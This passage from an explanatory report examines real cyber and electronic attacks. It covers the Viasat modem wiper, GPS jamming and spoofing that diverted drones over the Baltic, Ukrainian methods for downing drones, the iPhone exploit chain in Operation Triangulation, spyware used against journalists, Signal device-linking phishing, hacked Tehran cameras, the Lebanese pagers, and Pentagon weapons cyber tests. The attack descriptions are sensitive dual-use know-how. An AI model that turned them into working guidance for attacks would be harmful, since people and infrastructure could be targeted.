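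Viasat said that a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online quickly. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. The attackers disabled devices but did not steer them. The modems that sent the first flood of traffic may have been fully hijacked if they belonged to ordinary customers, but Viasat did not say who owned them.

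Even a detailed report from the victim can be incomplete. Viasat published its account on 30 March. The next day, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described AcidRain, a program that wipes modems and routers. Viasat later confirmed that the attackers had used it.

The attack's intended target is less certain than its method. Viasat said that the affected section of KA-SAT was a consumer service and that the government users it managed directly stayed connected. However, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, the Ukrainian military used some of the disabled modems. The United States and Britain judged that the attackers wanted to disrupt Ukrainian military command, and the European Union blamed Russia.

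### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic

Ukraine attacks Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland with long-range drones, which fly close to the Baltic states. In 2026 some of these drones came down in NATO countries. Ukraine and Lithuania blame Russian interference with satellite navigation. Russia denies steering the drones and says the incursions prove the Baltic states are helping Ukraine attack it, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026).

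In May, Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025. He said that interference peaked during Ukrainian drone attacks. *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (Sytas, 2026) reported that the online bus timetable in the port of Klaipėda stops working at those times because it relies on GPS.

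The count comes from Lithuania alone, but researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado also traced interference to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, each beside a known Russian electronic warfare unit. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, has condemned jamming and spoofing from Russian territory, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications.

Kuliešius put the range of the spoofing at 450 kilometres. The regulator estimated this from disturbances in ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their positions, according to LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026). The method matters because these signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. The limit in kilometres is roughly

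d ≈ 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and receiver in metres. For an antenna 25 metres up and an airliner at 11,000 metres, d is about 450 kilometres. For a drone at 100 metres, it is only about 60. Strike drones often fly low to avoid radar, so the Kaliningrad antennas may not reach many of the drones that strayed farther north. Transmitters nearer the ports are a likelier cause there.

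The table lists the main incidents from March to May. Its sources are *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, and press reports from Defense News, Finland's Demokraatti (*Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä*, 2026) and Croatia's Advance (*The War of Hidden Frequencies and the Baltic Boomerang*).

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Source |
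|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Varėna district, Lithuania | A drone crashed near a lake | OSW |
| 25 March | Krāslava, Latvia | A drone crashed in a village | OSW |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia | A drone hit a power plant's chimney, without disrupting the power supply | OSW |
| Late March and April | South-eastern Finland | Four drones came down, and one exploded | Demokraatti |
| 7 May | Rēzekne, Latvia | A strike on an oil depot damaged four empty tanks | Defense News, Advance |
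| 19 May | Estonia | A Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone | Defense News |
| 20 May | Vilnius, Lithuania | An alert sent people to shelters and closed the airport | Defense News |

Finland has produced the clearest finding on cause. On 9 September, after an investigation of about five months, its police and border guard concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed the four drones off course. The drones came from Ukraine and were not aimed at Finland, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Investigators examined the wreckage, analysed tracking data and exchanged information with Ukraine, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026). After a similar crash in August 2025, the head of Estonia's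 security service blamed Russian interference within days, on "very preliminary data", according to TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025).

The Finnish finding describes misdirection, which is much easier than aimed control. If jamming leaves a drone to navigate by compass and airspeed alone, a crosswind of 10 metres per second, which the drone cannot measure, will carry it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour. The jammer's operator controls neither the wind nor the drone's route, so cannot choose where it comes down.

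Spoofing a whole region has a similar result. Suppose the false signal makes every receiver in range calculate the same position. A drone's autopilot then steers in the direction from this false position to its target. If the false position is due south of the target, the drone flies north for as long as the signal lasts, even after passing the real target. A drone with a different target flies in a different direction. To bring a drone down on a chosen building, an attacker would need to know its programmed route and adjust the signal for that one drone in real time, as Sathaye and colleagues had to in their test chamber.

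Ukraine says that Russia diverts the drones on purpose. Russia may do so without choosing where they land, since a defender protecting an oil port only needs the drone to miss. An analysis from KAS, a German political foundation, notes that only a small number of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has launched towards north-western Russia have strayed, and attributes the crossings to Russia's defensive measures. The damage, to fields, a chimney and empty tanks, also looks more like the result of chance than of aim. A few of the cases could still be deliberate.

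The origin of more recent intruders is unclear. On 11 November at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). One drone crossed all three Baltic states, and its origin remained unknown (UNN, *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*). A drone also crossed Latvia's border on 27 November, and the Latvian military did not say where it came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

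Identifying the wreckage may not settle such cases in future. Lithuania warned in August that Russia might attack Baltic infrastructure with fake Ukrainian drones, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026).

### What Ukrainian units say they do

Closer to the front, both sides try to break the link between a drone and its pilot. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, an officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade with the call sign "Secret" described two methods that exploit how a drone's software responds when something goes wrong.

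In the first, the unit sends false commands that appear to come from the drone's operator. For a time it used a reconnect command, which made the drone drop its connection to the real pilot, fail to make a new one and fall to the ground. Like SkyJack, the method takes the pilot's place, but only to bring the drone down. To fly the drone somewhere else, the attacker would have to maintain a working link.

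The second method uses only jamming, without false commands. When jamming cuts the link, some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams such a drone until it turns back, then stops jamming so that it comes forward again. By repeating this, "Secret" said, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. The unit is crudely steering the drone through a feature its designers added to keep it from being lost.

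These methods do not last. "Secret" said that the unit's ability to bring down a type of drone can disappear overnight when Russian engineers change the drone's software or hardware. Pilots on both sides have also moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which the unit's equipment cannot reach. Replacing equipment takes longer than changing software. The unit once waited ten or eleven months for 12 devices when it needed about 150.

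The account is first-hand and specific, and Russia's repeated changes suggest that Ukrainian jamming has some effect. The unit showed the newspaper a map on which Russian drones took different routes after the unit installed its equipment. But "Secret" did not say how many drones ignored the false command or flew through the jamming.

### Lima and the suppression figures

Ukraine makes its largest claims about Lima, a network of ground antennas that jams the navigation of missiles, guided bombs and drones or sends them false signals. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Indian newspaper Mint, the unit that operates Lima, Night Watch, says Lima's signals reach about 120 miles. The unit says that in November 2025 Lima sent a false signal to a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile, which changed direction and broke up under the stress of its speed. It also says that in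 2026 Lima made two ballistic missiles aimed at a government site in Kyiv fall into the Dnipro river.

At around that time, navigation apps on many phones in Kyiv showed their users in Peru. This is good evidence that someone was spoofing satellite navigation over the city, because ordinary people could see it. But the spoofing may not have brought down the missiles, since missiles also fail on their own. Ukraine won't say how often electronic warfare was responsible, and the cause can be hard to determine. Several Ukrainian and Western air-defence experts told the Journal that a system like Lima can foil ballistic missile attacks, but Russian ballistic missiles still got through Kyiv's defences during the year.

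Officers said that Lima sometimes also interferes with Ukraine's own drones, and such interference can divert a weapon into a civilian area. Russian interference causes the same problem in the Baltic.

The development of Lima is stronger evidence that both sides adapted than that the jamming worked. At the end of 2024, Night Watch found that Russian drones and missiles were using Chinese-made antenna arrays that detect where a jamming signal comes from and reduce their sensitivity in that direction. An array with N antennas can block up to N − 1 directions, so more antennas force the jammer to transmit from more places. Night Watch and Lima's maker took three months to find a countermeasure. Russia then increased the number of antennas from four to eight, then 16, then 32, each time after an update to Lima. It probably wouldn't have kept paying for larger arrays if the jamming had had no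 effect.

An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces estimated that electronic warfare suppresses 70 to 95 percent of the radio-controlled drones detected in one sector of the front. The Ukrainian manufacturer Phantom Defense reports that its systems detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500, or 65 percent. It says it confirmed these results with video intercepted from the drones. That is stronger evidence than the officer's estimate, although the company has a commercial interest in the results.

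Both figures leave out the drones that nobody detected, and the officer's also leaves out drones that do not depend on radio. Suppose 100 drones attack a position. Forty use a fibre-optic cable or guide themselves by camera, so jamming the pilot's link doesn't stop them. Of the other 60, the defenders detect 50 and suppress 40. The officer's measure gives a success rate of 80 percent, but the defenders have stopped only 40 percent of the drones. As more drones fly without radio, the officer's figure can stay high while the share of all drones stopped falls.

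### Russian claims about Ukrainian drones

Russian state media make their own claims, which also come from a party to the war. In July 2026, the Russian war correspondent Aleksandr Sladkov described sitting beside a soldier who could see through the camera of an approaching Ukrainian drone. He said the army was already using the method widely, according to *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА в режиме реального времени* (Теляшев, 2026), a report on the state news site Vesti. The report doesn't give the place or the type of drone, so outsiders cannot check the incident. The ability is plausible, though, because Phantom Defense says it intercepts video from Russian drones, and militants in Iraq intercepted video from Predator drones.

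A second claim concerns the Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone. On 6 December Vesti reported that Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone development centre, said engineers had worked out how the drone's software operates. They did this by using AI hacking tools and a flight simulator to make the software fly missions and find and destroy targets. Kuzyakin said this also gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used, according to Миронов (2026), in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*.

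Both sides routinely study captured drones. Матюшенко's *Що бачить російский дрон* describes a Ukrainian workshop that analyses the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost continuously. Kuzyakin's claim is therefore believable in outline, but Vesti's report includes no code, test results or outside confirmation.

If the claim is true, the engineers could look for a software weakness that Hornets share. They could try thousands of altered scenes on the simulated drone to learn which ones its target recognition misreads, without risking anything or alerting Ukraine. Ukraine could respond by changing the software, as Russian engineers do when a jamming method starts to work. In the remarks Vesti quotes, the designer Kuzyakin described only simulated flights and did not claim that Russia had taken control of a Hornet in the air.

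## Cases involving phones, cameras and other personal devices

A phone stores its owner's messages and contacts, tracks their location and has a microphone, so attackers usually gain more by spying through it than by disabling it. Attacks on phones are often better documented than drone losses in war, because the owner still has the device and can give it to investigators.

### How investigators uncovered Operation Triangulation

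Early in 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed strange traffic on its Wi-Fi network for phones. Several iPhones belonging to staff at its Moscow headquarters had contacted Apple's messaging servers and then exchanged data with unfamiliar servers. The activity stopped whenever a phone restarted. Kaspersky (2023) named the attack Operation Triangulation and dated its oldest traces to 2019.

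Encryption hid the content of the traffic, so the investigators knew when something had happened but not what. The available tools for copying everything on a phone did not work on recent iPhones, so they used ordinary backups instead. A backup contains many timestamped records, such as when a folder changed or how much data a program sent, and software can sort these into a single timeline. Kaspersky assumed the attackers were listening through the phones' microphones, so the team met in person, with phones in airplane mode or sometimes in bags that block radio signals.

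The backups contained no malicious program, so the investigators looked for entries that recurred at the times of the suspicious traffic, and found two. One showed that a program Apple had retired years earlier was sending data. The other showed that a folder for message attachments had changed seconds earlier. The folder was empty, which suggested that something had just deleted a file. With these clues the team could recognise infected phones, but it still didn't know how the attack worked.

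Kaspersky's investigators had to capture the attack as it happened. They routed the traffic of previously infected phones through their own server and waited for the attackers to return. Each stage of the attack had its own encryption, so the team altered the attackers' code in transit to use keys they knew. The original attachment was harder to obtain because the attack deleted it. The team changed a few bytes of the encrypted file on its way to a phone, so the download failed, the exploit never ran, and the key to the file stayed on the phone. After several months, Kaspersky had recovered every stage and reported four previously unknown flaws to Apple.

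### From a message to full control

The zero-click attack began with an iMessage whose attachment the iPhone processed automatically. The message was malformed, so the phone showed no notification. A flaw in the software that handled the attachment let the file run the attackers' code.

The iPhone's operating system confines each app to its own area, called a sandbox, so a hijacked messaging app should not be able to read another app's data. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. According to Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation*, a second flaw let the attackers read and write the phone's entire physical memory, including the part the kernel uses.

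On many devices that would have been enough for complete control. But Apple had added a hardware protection that guards the system even after an attacker can tamper with the kernel's memory (Schneier, 2024, *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*). The attackers got past it with a hardware function that Apple's own software did not use and that no public document described. Kaspersky thinks the function was left over from testing or debugging, but doesn't know how the attackers found out about it.

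The attackers could now run any program they wanted. They first removed traces of the message, then opened a hidden browser window that loaded further exploits from their own web page. They also checked whether the phone might belong to a security researcher. Kaspersky found that two small programs examined the device and sent back the results before the attackers decided whether to install their spyware. One drew a yellow triangle to identify the phone's graphics hardware, which gave the operation its name. The other deleted crash logs and searched several databases for signs of the attachment. This second program contained a description of the attachment, from which the investigators learned what kind of file to look for.

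The spyware could record sound, track location, and copy saved passwords and messages from WhatsApp and Telegram. The attackers could set it to stop recording when the owner turned on the screen. Kaspersky also found that the spyware existed only in the phone's working memory, so restarting the phone erased it. Without a restart, it removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. This left little evidence, but the attackers had to send a new message to reinfect the phone after every restart. Kaspersky could capture the attack only because of these repeated infections.

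Dark Reading's *'Operation Triangulation' Spyware Attackers Bypass iPhone Memory Protections* lists Kaspersky among the targets, along with Russian diplomats and other officials. Schneier quotes an estimate of "dozens if not thousands" of infected iPhones over four years, a range too wide to establish how many were infected. Kaspersky has not named the attackers.

### Phones attacked in 2025 and 2026

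Much of the public evidence on phone spyware comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and from Amnesty International's Security Lab. Both examine phones for journalists and activists.

On 29 April 2025 Apple warned a group of iPhone users that someone had targeted them with advanced spyware. Two of them, both journalists, let researchers examine their phones, and Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) confirmed that the spyware was Graphite, made by the Israeli company Paragon. Both phones had contacted the same Graphite server, which Citizen Lab took as evidence that a single Paragon customer had targeted both journalists. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers got in during January and early February, before Apple released a patch, so the phones were fully up to date.

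Serbia has the largest recent group of cases. Students there have led mass protests since a railway station canopy collapsed in November 2024, killing 16 people. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, reported that attackers had targeted 14 people, including a member of parliament and a local official (CyberScoop, 2026). Laboratories had by then confirmed infections on three of their phones. The SHARE Foundation says the other 11 people had received warnings from Apple.

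One of the three was a student's iPhone. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) found that a zero-click message had installed Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, in December 2025 or January 2026. Citizen Lab believes iOS 18.4.1, which Apple released in April 2025, closes the flaw, which suggests the student's phone was running older software. If so, an update would have stopped this attack, whereas no update could have protected the two journalists in January 2025. In October Citizen Lab added the rector of the University of Belgrade, Vladan Đokić, to the confirmed Pegasus victims.

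The other two Serbian phones ran Android and contained NoviSpy, a Serbian-made program. The SHARE Foundation says the authorities installed it while they were detaining students, according to Adnkronos' *Serbia, ‘spyware used against student protest members’*. An attacker with physical access to a phone doesn't need a zero-click exploit to install spyware.

Attackers can also trick the owner into installing spyware. In April 2026 the digital-rights group Access Now described a campaign against two Egyptian journalists that used ProSpy, Android spyware that poses as a messaging app. The security company Lookout judged that the attackers were most likely hackers for hire. Neither journalist lost an account, so the evidence in their cases is the malware on the attackers' servers, not an infected phone. The same campaign did take over a Lebanese journalist's Apple account in 2025, according to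 Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian APT Group*.

In October 2026, Citizen Lab and the security company Confiant described a way to infect devices through adverts, without sending the owner a message or tricking them. When someone opens an app that shows adverts, an automated auction sells the space, and the bidders receive data about the device. Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company, used such data to pick out individuals and show them adverts containing malicious code, which ran as soon as the advert appeared (ITPro, *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware*). This method infected at least 45 devices at the news network Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025 with spyware from another Israeli firm, Candiru.

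Discover-Tech also aimed hundreds of thousands of adverts at staff of NATO, the European Commission and other organisations, according to ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026). An advert reaching a NATO employee does not prove that their phone was infected. Google listed the company as a certified advertising vendor until it saw the findings.

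### Whose phones get examined

All these numbers depend on who has their phone checked. Of the 14 people in Serbia, 12 found out from Apple's warnings, according to Polskie Radio (2026). Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes two Serbian journalists who received Pegasus links in early 2025, became suspicious of the messages and took their phones to Amnesty. A good zero-click attack shows its victim no signs, so a victim who receives no warning has no reason to ask for help. Kaspersky found Triangulation because it was one of the targets and monitored its own network, and even there the traces of the attack went back four years.

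The type of phone also affects how many cases investigators find. In 2021 Amnesty checked 67 phones whose numbers were on a list of possible Pegasus targets that journalists had obtained, and found traces of an infection or an attempt on 37, according to XDA Developers' *Zero-click iMessage exploit was used to spy on journalists*. Only three of the 15 Android phones had traces (20 percent), compared with 34 of the other 52 (65 percent). The researchers warned that Android keeps less complete logs. If attackers had targeted both groups equally often, about ten of the Android phones should have had traces, so the examination would have missed about seven. The published cases may therefore make iPhones look like the more common target only because iPhones keep better records.

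Neither percentage applies to phones in general, since every phone number came from a list of likely targets. The cases show that abuses happened, but not what share of governments' spyware use they make up. NSO Group says it licenses Pegasus only to government agencies, to fight terrorism and serious crime. A drug trafficker whose phone the police have infected is unlikely to take it to Amnesty, so the laboratories would mostly see abuses even if abuses were rare.

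Apple's warnings reach some iPhone owners who suspected nothing. Citizen Lab treats a warning as strong evidence that someone targeted the phone, and advises owners to assume it is infected until an expert has checked it. Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton expects more Serbian cases because one case has often led to many others in past investigations, according to European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026).

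### Soldiers' phones in Ukraine

Armies rarely publish examinations of their soldiers' phones, so most of what outsiders know about attacks on those phones comes from governments and from companies that track the attackers' servers and messages. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, described several Russia-aligned groups trying to get into accounts on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and attributed the effort largely to the war in Ukraine.

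The most widely used method exploits a Signal feature that lets a person use one account on several devices. Signal adds a new device when the owner scans a code with their phone, and the attackers disguise such a code as a group invitation or a security alert. If a soldier scans it, the attackers' device joins the account and receives its own copy of every new message, so they don't need to break Signal's encryption. Some of the codes were inside fake versions of apps that the Ukrainian military uses, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian hackers target Signal accounts in growing espionage effort*.

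Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, has reportedly also linked Signal accounts on phones captured on the battlefield to Russian systems. A captured soldier's account can remain in a unit's group chat until someone removes it, so one phone may expose the whole unit.

Other groups prefer malware that steals messages directly from Android and Windows devices, according to Cyble's *Russia-Linked Actors Exploiting Signal Messenger’s “Linked Devices” Feature for Espionage in Ukraine* (2025). An earlier case shows why claims about such malware need care. Around 2013 a Ukrainian officer wrote an app that sped up the aiming of howitzers, and reported up to 9,000 users. Calibre Defence reports that Russian military hackers made a malicious copy that tracked the soldiers who downloaded it. CrowdStrike, the American security company that first reported the malware, later cut its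 estimate of Ukraine's howitzer losses, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the app had caused losses.

The technique has spread well beyond Ukraine. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA (2026) warned that hackers tied to Russian intelligence had entered thousands of messaging accounts worldwide by deceiving their owners, and that the targets included current and former US officials and military personnel. Whoever controls an account can also send messages as its owner and deceive people who trust that name. An update attributed part of the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, who were working within its border guards, according to HSToday's *FBI and CISA Say Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging*. The agencies did not say how many of the accounts belonged to soldiers.

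### Street cameras in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Financial Times reported that Israel had used Tehran's traffic cameras to prepare the strike. Two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, told the Associated Press the same (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). The second source said that Israel had for years had access to almost all the city's traffic cameras and sent their data to servers in Israel.

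At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms then helped work out who guarded whom, where the guards lived and which routes they took to work. Sorting through that much video once took teams of analysts weeks or months. According to experts the Associated Press interviewed, AI can now search it almost immediately, so a network of ordinary cameras is now much more useful to whoever breaks into it.

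Other evidence supports the claim that outsiders could see through Tehran's cameras. In 2022 a group said it had hacked more than 5,000 of them and published footage and internal data. In September 2025 a senior Iranian member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, said publicly that all the cameras at the city's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". It is less certain how much the cameras contributed to the strike. The two news organisations may have relied on the same people, and an intelligence service may want its enemies to believe that it sees everything. Israel also had help besides the cameras. JNS's *Israel ‘hacked’ Tehran’s traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei’s location*, which summarises the Financial Times account, reports that the CIA learned of the meeting Khamenei would attend that morning, and that Israel disrupted about ten phone masts nearby to stop warnings getting through.

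Iran appears to have tried the same method. From the first day of the war, the Israeli company Check Point recorded a sharp rise in attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, and soon after in Lebanon. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) attributes these attempts to Iran-linked groups and argues that Iran uses cameras to see where its missiles land and perhaps to choose targets. In June 2025, Iran reportedly took control of a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science just before a ballistic missile hit the institute.

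Check Point counted attempts, not successes, and it sells protection against such attacks. But the timing fits its explanation, since all but one of those countries had also come under missile fire linked to Iran. The attempts used known flaws in cameras from the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua. The companies had already released patches for every flaw, including one from 2017.

Israeli media reported that Hamas used hacked cameras to follow army patrols before its attack of 7 October 2023, and Ukrainian officials have accused Russia of hacking cameras near missile targets. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told the Associated Press that a 2026 scan found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds worldwide. A camera in a private home can be as useful to an attacker as a police camera, and the DJI robot vacuum case showed that a single server fault can expose thousands of home cameras.

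Governments have started to treat their own cameras as a danger. According to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June 2026 that after Khamenei's death Russia switched off a camera system meant to protect its leadership.

### The exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon

Fear of phone surveillance helped expose Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, to a different kind of attack. The group had told its members to give up mobile phones because Israel could track them, and issued pagers, which only receive short messages. On 17 September 2024, thousands of these pagers exploded almost simultaneously across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and handheld radios exploded the next day. Within days the Lebanese health ministry had counted 37 dead, including two children, and about 3,000 wounded. Later death counts are slightly higher. In November 2024 Israel's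 prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

The pager attack on Hezbollah was a supply-chain attack. Reuters and The Washington Post reported that Israel's intelligence service had arranged for the pagers to be made with explosives hidden inside and had sold them through intermediaries, so it did not need to find a flaw in them. The Taiwanese company whose brand they carried said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. A message sent over the paging network set them off. Patches and encryption do not protect against a device built to kill its user. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had passed some of the pagers through airport-style scanners and found nothing.

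Lawyers disagree about whether the attack was legal. Israel is a party to Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans booby-traps and similar devices in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects" built to contain explosives. William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, concluded in an analysis for the Lieber Institute at West Point that the pagers probably fell under this ban. The ban covers devices set off by remote control as well as booby-traps, which go off when the victim disturbs them, so defenders of the attack cannot rely on the fact that Israel detonated the pagers remotely. They have a better argument that a pager an armed group issues for its own communications is military equipment, not a harmless object.

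The other dispute is about whom the pagers harmed. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that attacking thousands of people at once without knowing who held each device, or where, violated international human rights law. Supporters of the operation reply that Hezbollah had distributed the pagers to its own members and that the small charges did less harm to bystanders than air strikes would have. That defence depends on which members had the pagers, because Hezbollah also runs hospitals and social services, and the law of war protects its medical and civilian staff unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Israel would have needed good grounds to believe that the pagers were going to fighters, and it has not published the intelligence it relied on.

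## Official security tests of weapons and networks

Governments pay people to try to break into government systems before an enemy does. These tests avoid some of the bias in published demonstrations because the testers also report on systems that withstood attack. But many of the details are secret, and the people responsible for a weapon often dispute the results.

### How testers attack a weapon

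US military testers usually test a new weapon's cybersecurity in two stages. In the first, they work with its developers to study the design, scan the software for known flaws and try possible ways to break in, so that the developers can fix problems while changes are still fairly cheap. In the second, a red team, which plays the enemy, attacks the weapon while ordinary crews operate it. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), Pentagon policies call for this stage to include network defenders and the other systems that exchange data with the weapon.

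The red team tests the crew as well as the machine. If it gets into the computer that controls a ship's engines, for example, the testers record whether security controls stopped them at any point, whether the crew noticed, whether the crew could force them out, and whether the engines came back into use. If nobody notices, the testers reveal themselves so they can learn how the crew responds.

### What the testers achieved

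GAO's 2018 review found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons tested. It described individual tests without naming the weapons. In one, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, testers took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw. A third team put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

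The attacks took little skill. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with its default password unchanged, so testers could look it up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months on a target and will hardly care whether guessing a password takes hours or days. But a password that can be guessed in seconds also lets in less determined attackers.

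Some operators never noticed the testers who had broken into their systems. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no effort to hide. Several weapons logged the intrusion, but nobody read the logs. On one weapon, the alarm software correctly identified the attack, but it always showed red, so operators had learned to ignore it. When testers rebooted another system to interrupt its mission, the operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes.

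Testers also got in through flaws that earlier testers had reported. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 reported flaws, and the new team used the unfixed flaws to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution but that it was not applied because of a contractor's error.

### Why programme offices discounted the results

Officials from one programme told GAO that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another complained that the testers had asked for details of their system's design. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy has far more time and money than a test team, so the extra access makes up for the months of spying that testers have no time to do.

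The officials' objection is partly fair for tests that started with inside access, because these do not show how hard it would be to get in. It is much weaker for a default password that anyone can find online. Access made a difference in at least one case, where the weapon kept out remote attackers but not people who could physically reach it. How serious that weakness is depends on who can get near the weapon.

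Other officials were confident that their systems were secure because they had installed the required security controls, though some of those systems had never been tested. GAO described a weapon with a standard control that limited users to the functions they needed for their jobs. But the system's internal messages were not encrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in as the administrator.

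The tests also missed flaws that an enemy might find. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Contractors' networks were sometimes off limits, and the tests generally left out industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines. Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. A test that finds no flaws therefore does not prove that a weapon is secure, though formal verification can prove specific properties of its software.

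GAO published examples of these problems but not the number of weapons that had each one. It also cautioned that developers may fix a flaw before the weapon enters service. In a later review, GAO found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing. But some of the contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors are responsible only for what their contracts specify.

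### The Pentagon's figures for 2025

The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress every year on whether weapons work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives three main judgements and compares them with the previous nine years.

| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective (can carry out its missions) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
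| Suitable (reliable, available and safe enough to use) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable (keeps its critical functions under attack) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Four of the other six systems in the survivability row for 2025 were not survivable, and two were partly survivable. DOT&E attributed these results mainly to cyber weaknesses.

The rise from 30 to 50 percent does not establish that weapons have become harder to attack. If the true share had stayed at 30 percent, the chance that a group of 12 would include at least six survivable systems is

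P = Σ C(12, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 12

which is about 0.12, or one in eight. DOT&E also evaluates different systems each year, so an easier mix could produce the same rise. The other two measures fell over the same period, and anyone who treats the survivability figure as progress would have to explain why weapons became less effective and less reliable at the same time.

When DOT&E assesses survivability, it considers physical attack, jamming and other interference with radio signals, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyberattack. A vehicle with flawless software can therefore fail because an enemy missile destroys it too easily. Among the threats that do not involve physical impact, DOT&E tests against cyberattack most often. Cyber weaknesses may therefore dominate the results partly because testers look for them more than for weaknesses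 to jamming.

Some systems have no rating. Of DOT&E's 28 evaluation reports, 10 lacked the data for a full assessment. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and one common limitation it listed was that testers were not allowed to attack some networks. It also said the Pentagon needs more trained staff for its cyber red teams.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce and drop any functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff each had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

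DOT&E staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in defending their office, but GAO reached a similar conclusion about the office's capacity. The cuts also make future figures harder to interpret, because if DOT&E reports fewer cyber weaknesses in 2027, weapons may have improved or the office may have missed more.

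Testers also tend to join weapons programs late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit of testing policy, found that the rules covering most weapons spending did not fully reflect good practice such as involving testers early. It made 13 recommendations, all still open in March 2026. The Pentagon and the services agreed at least partly with 12, and some planned changes will take until 2027 or later.

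### The Army's NGC2 memo

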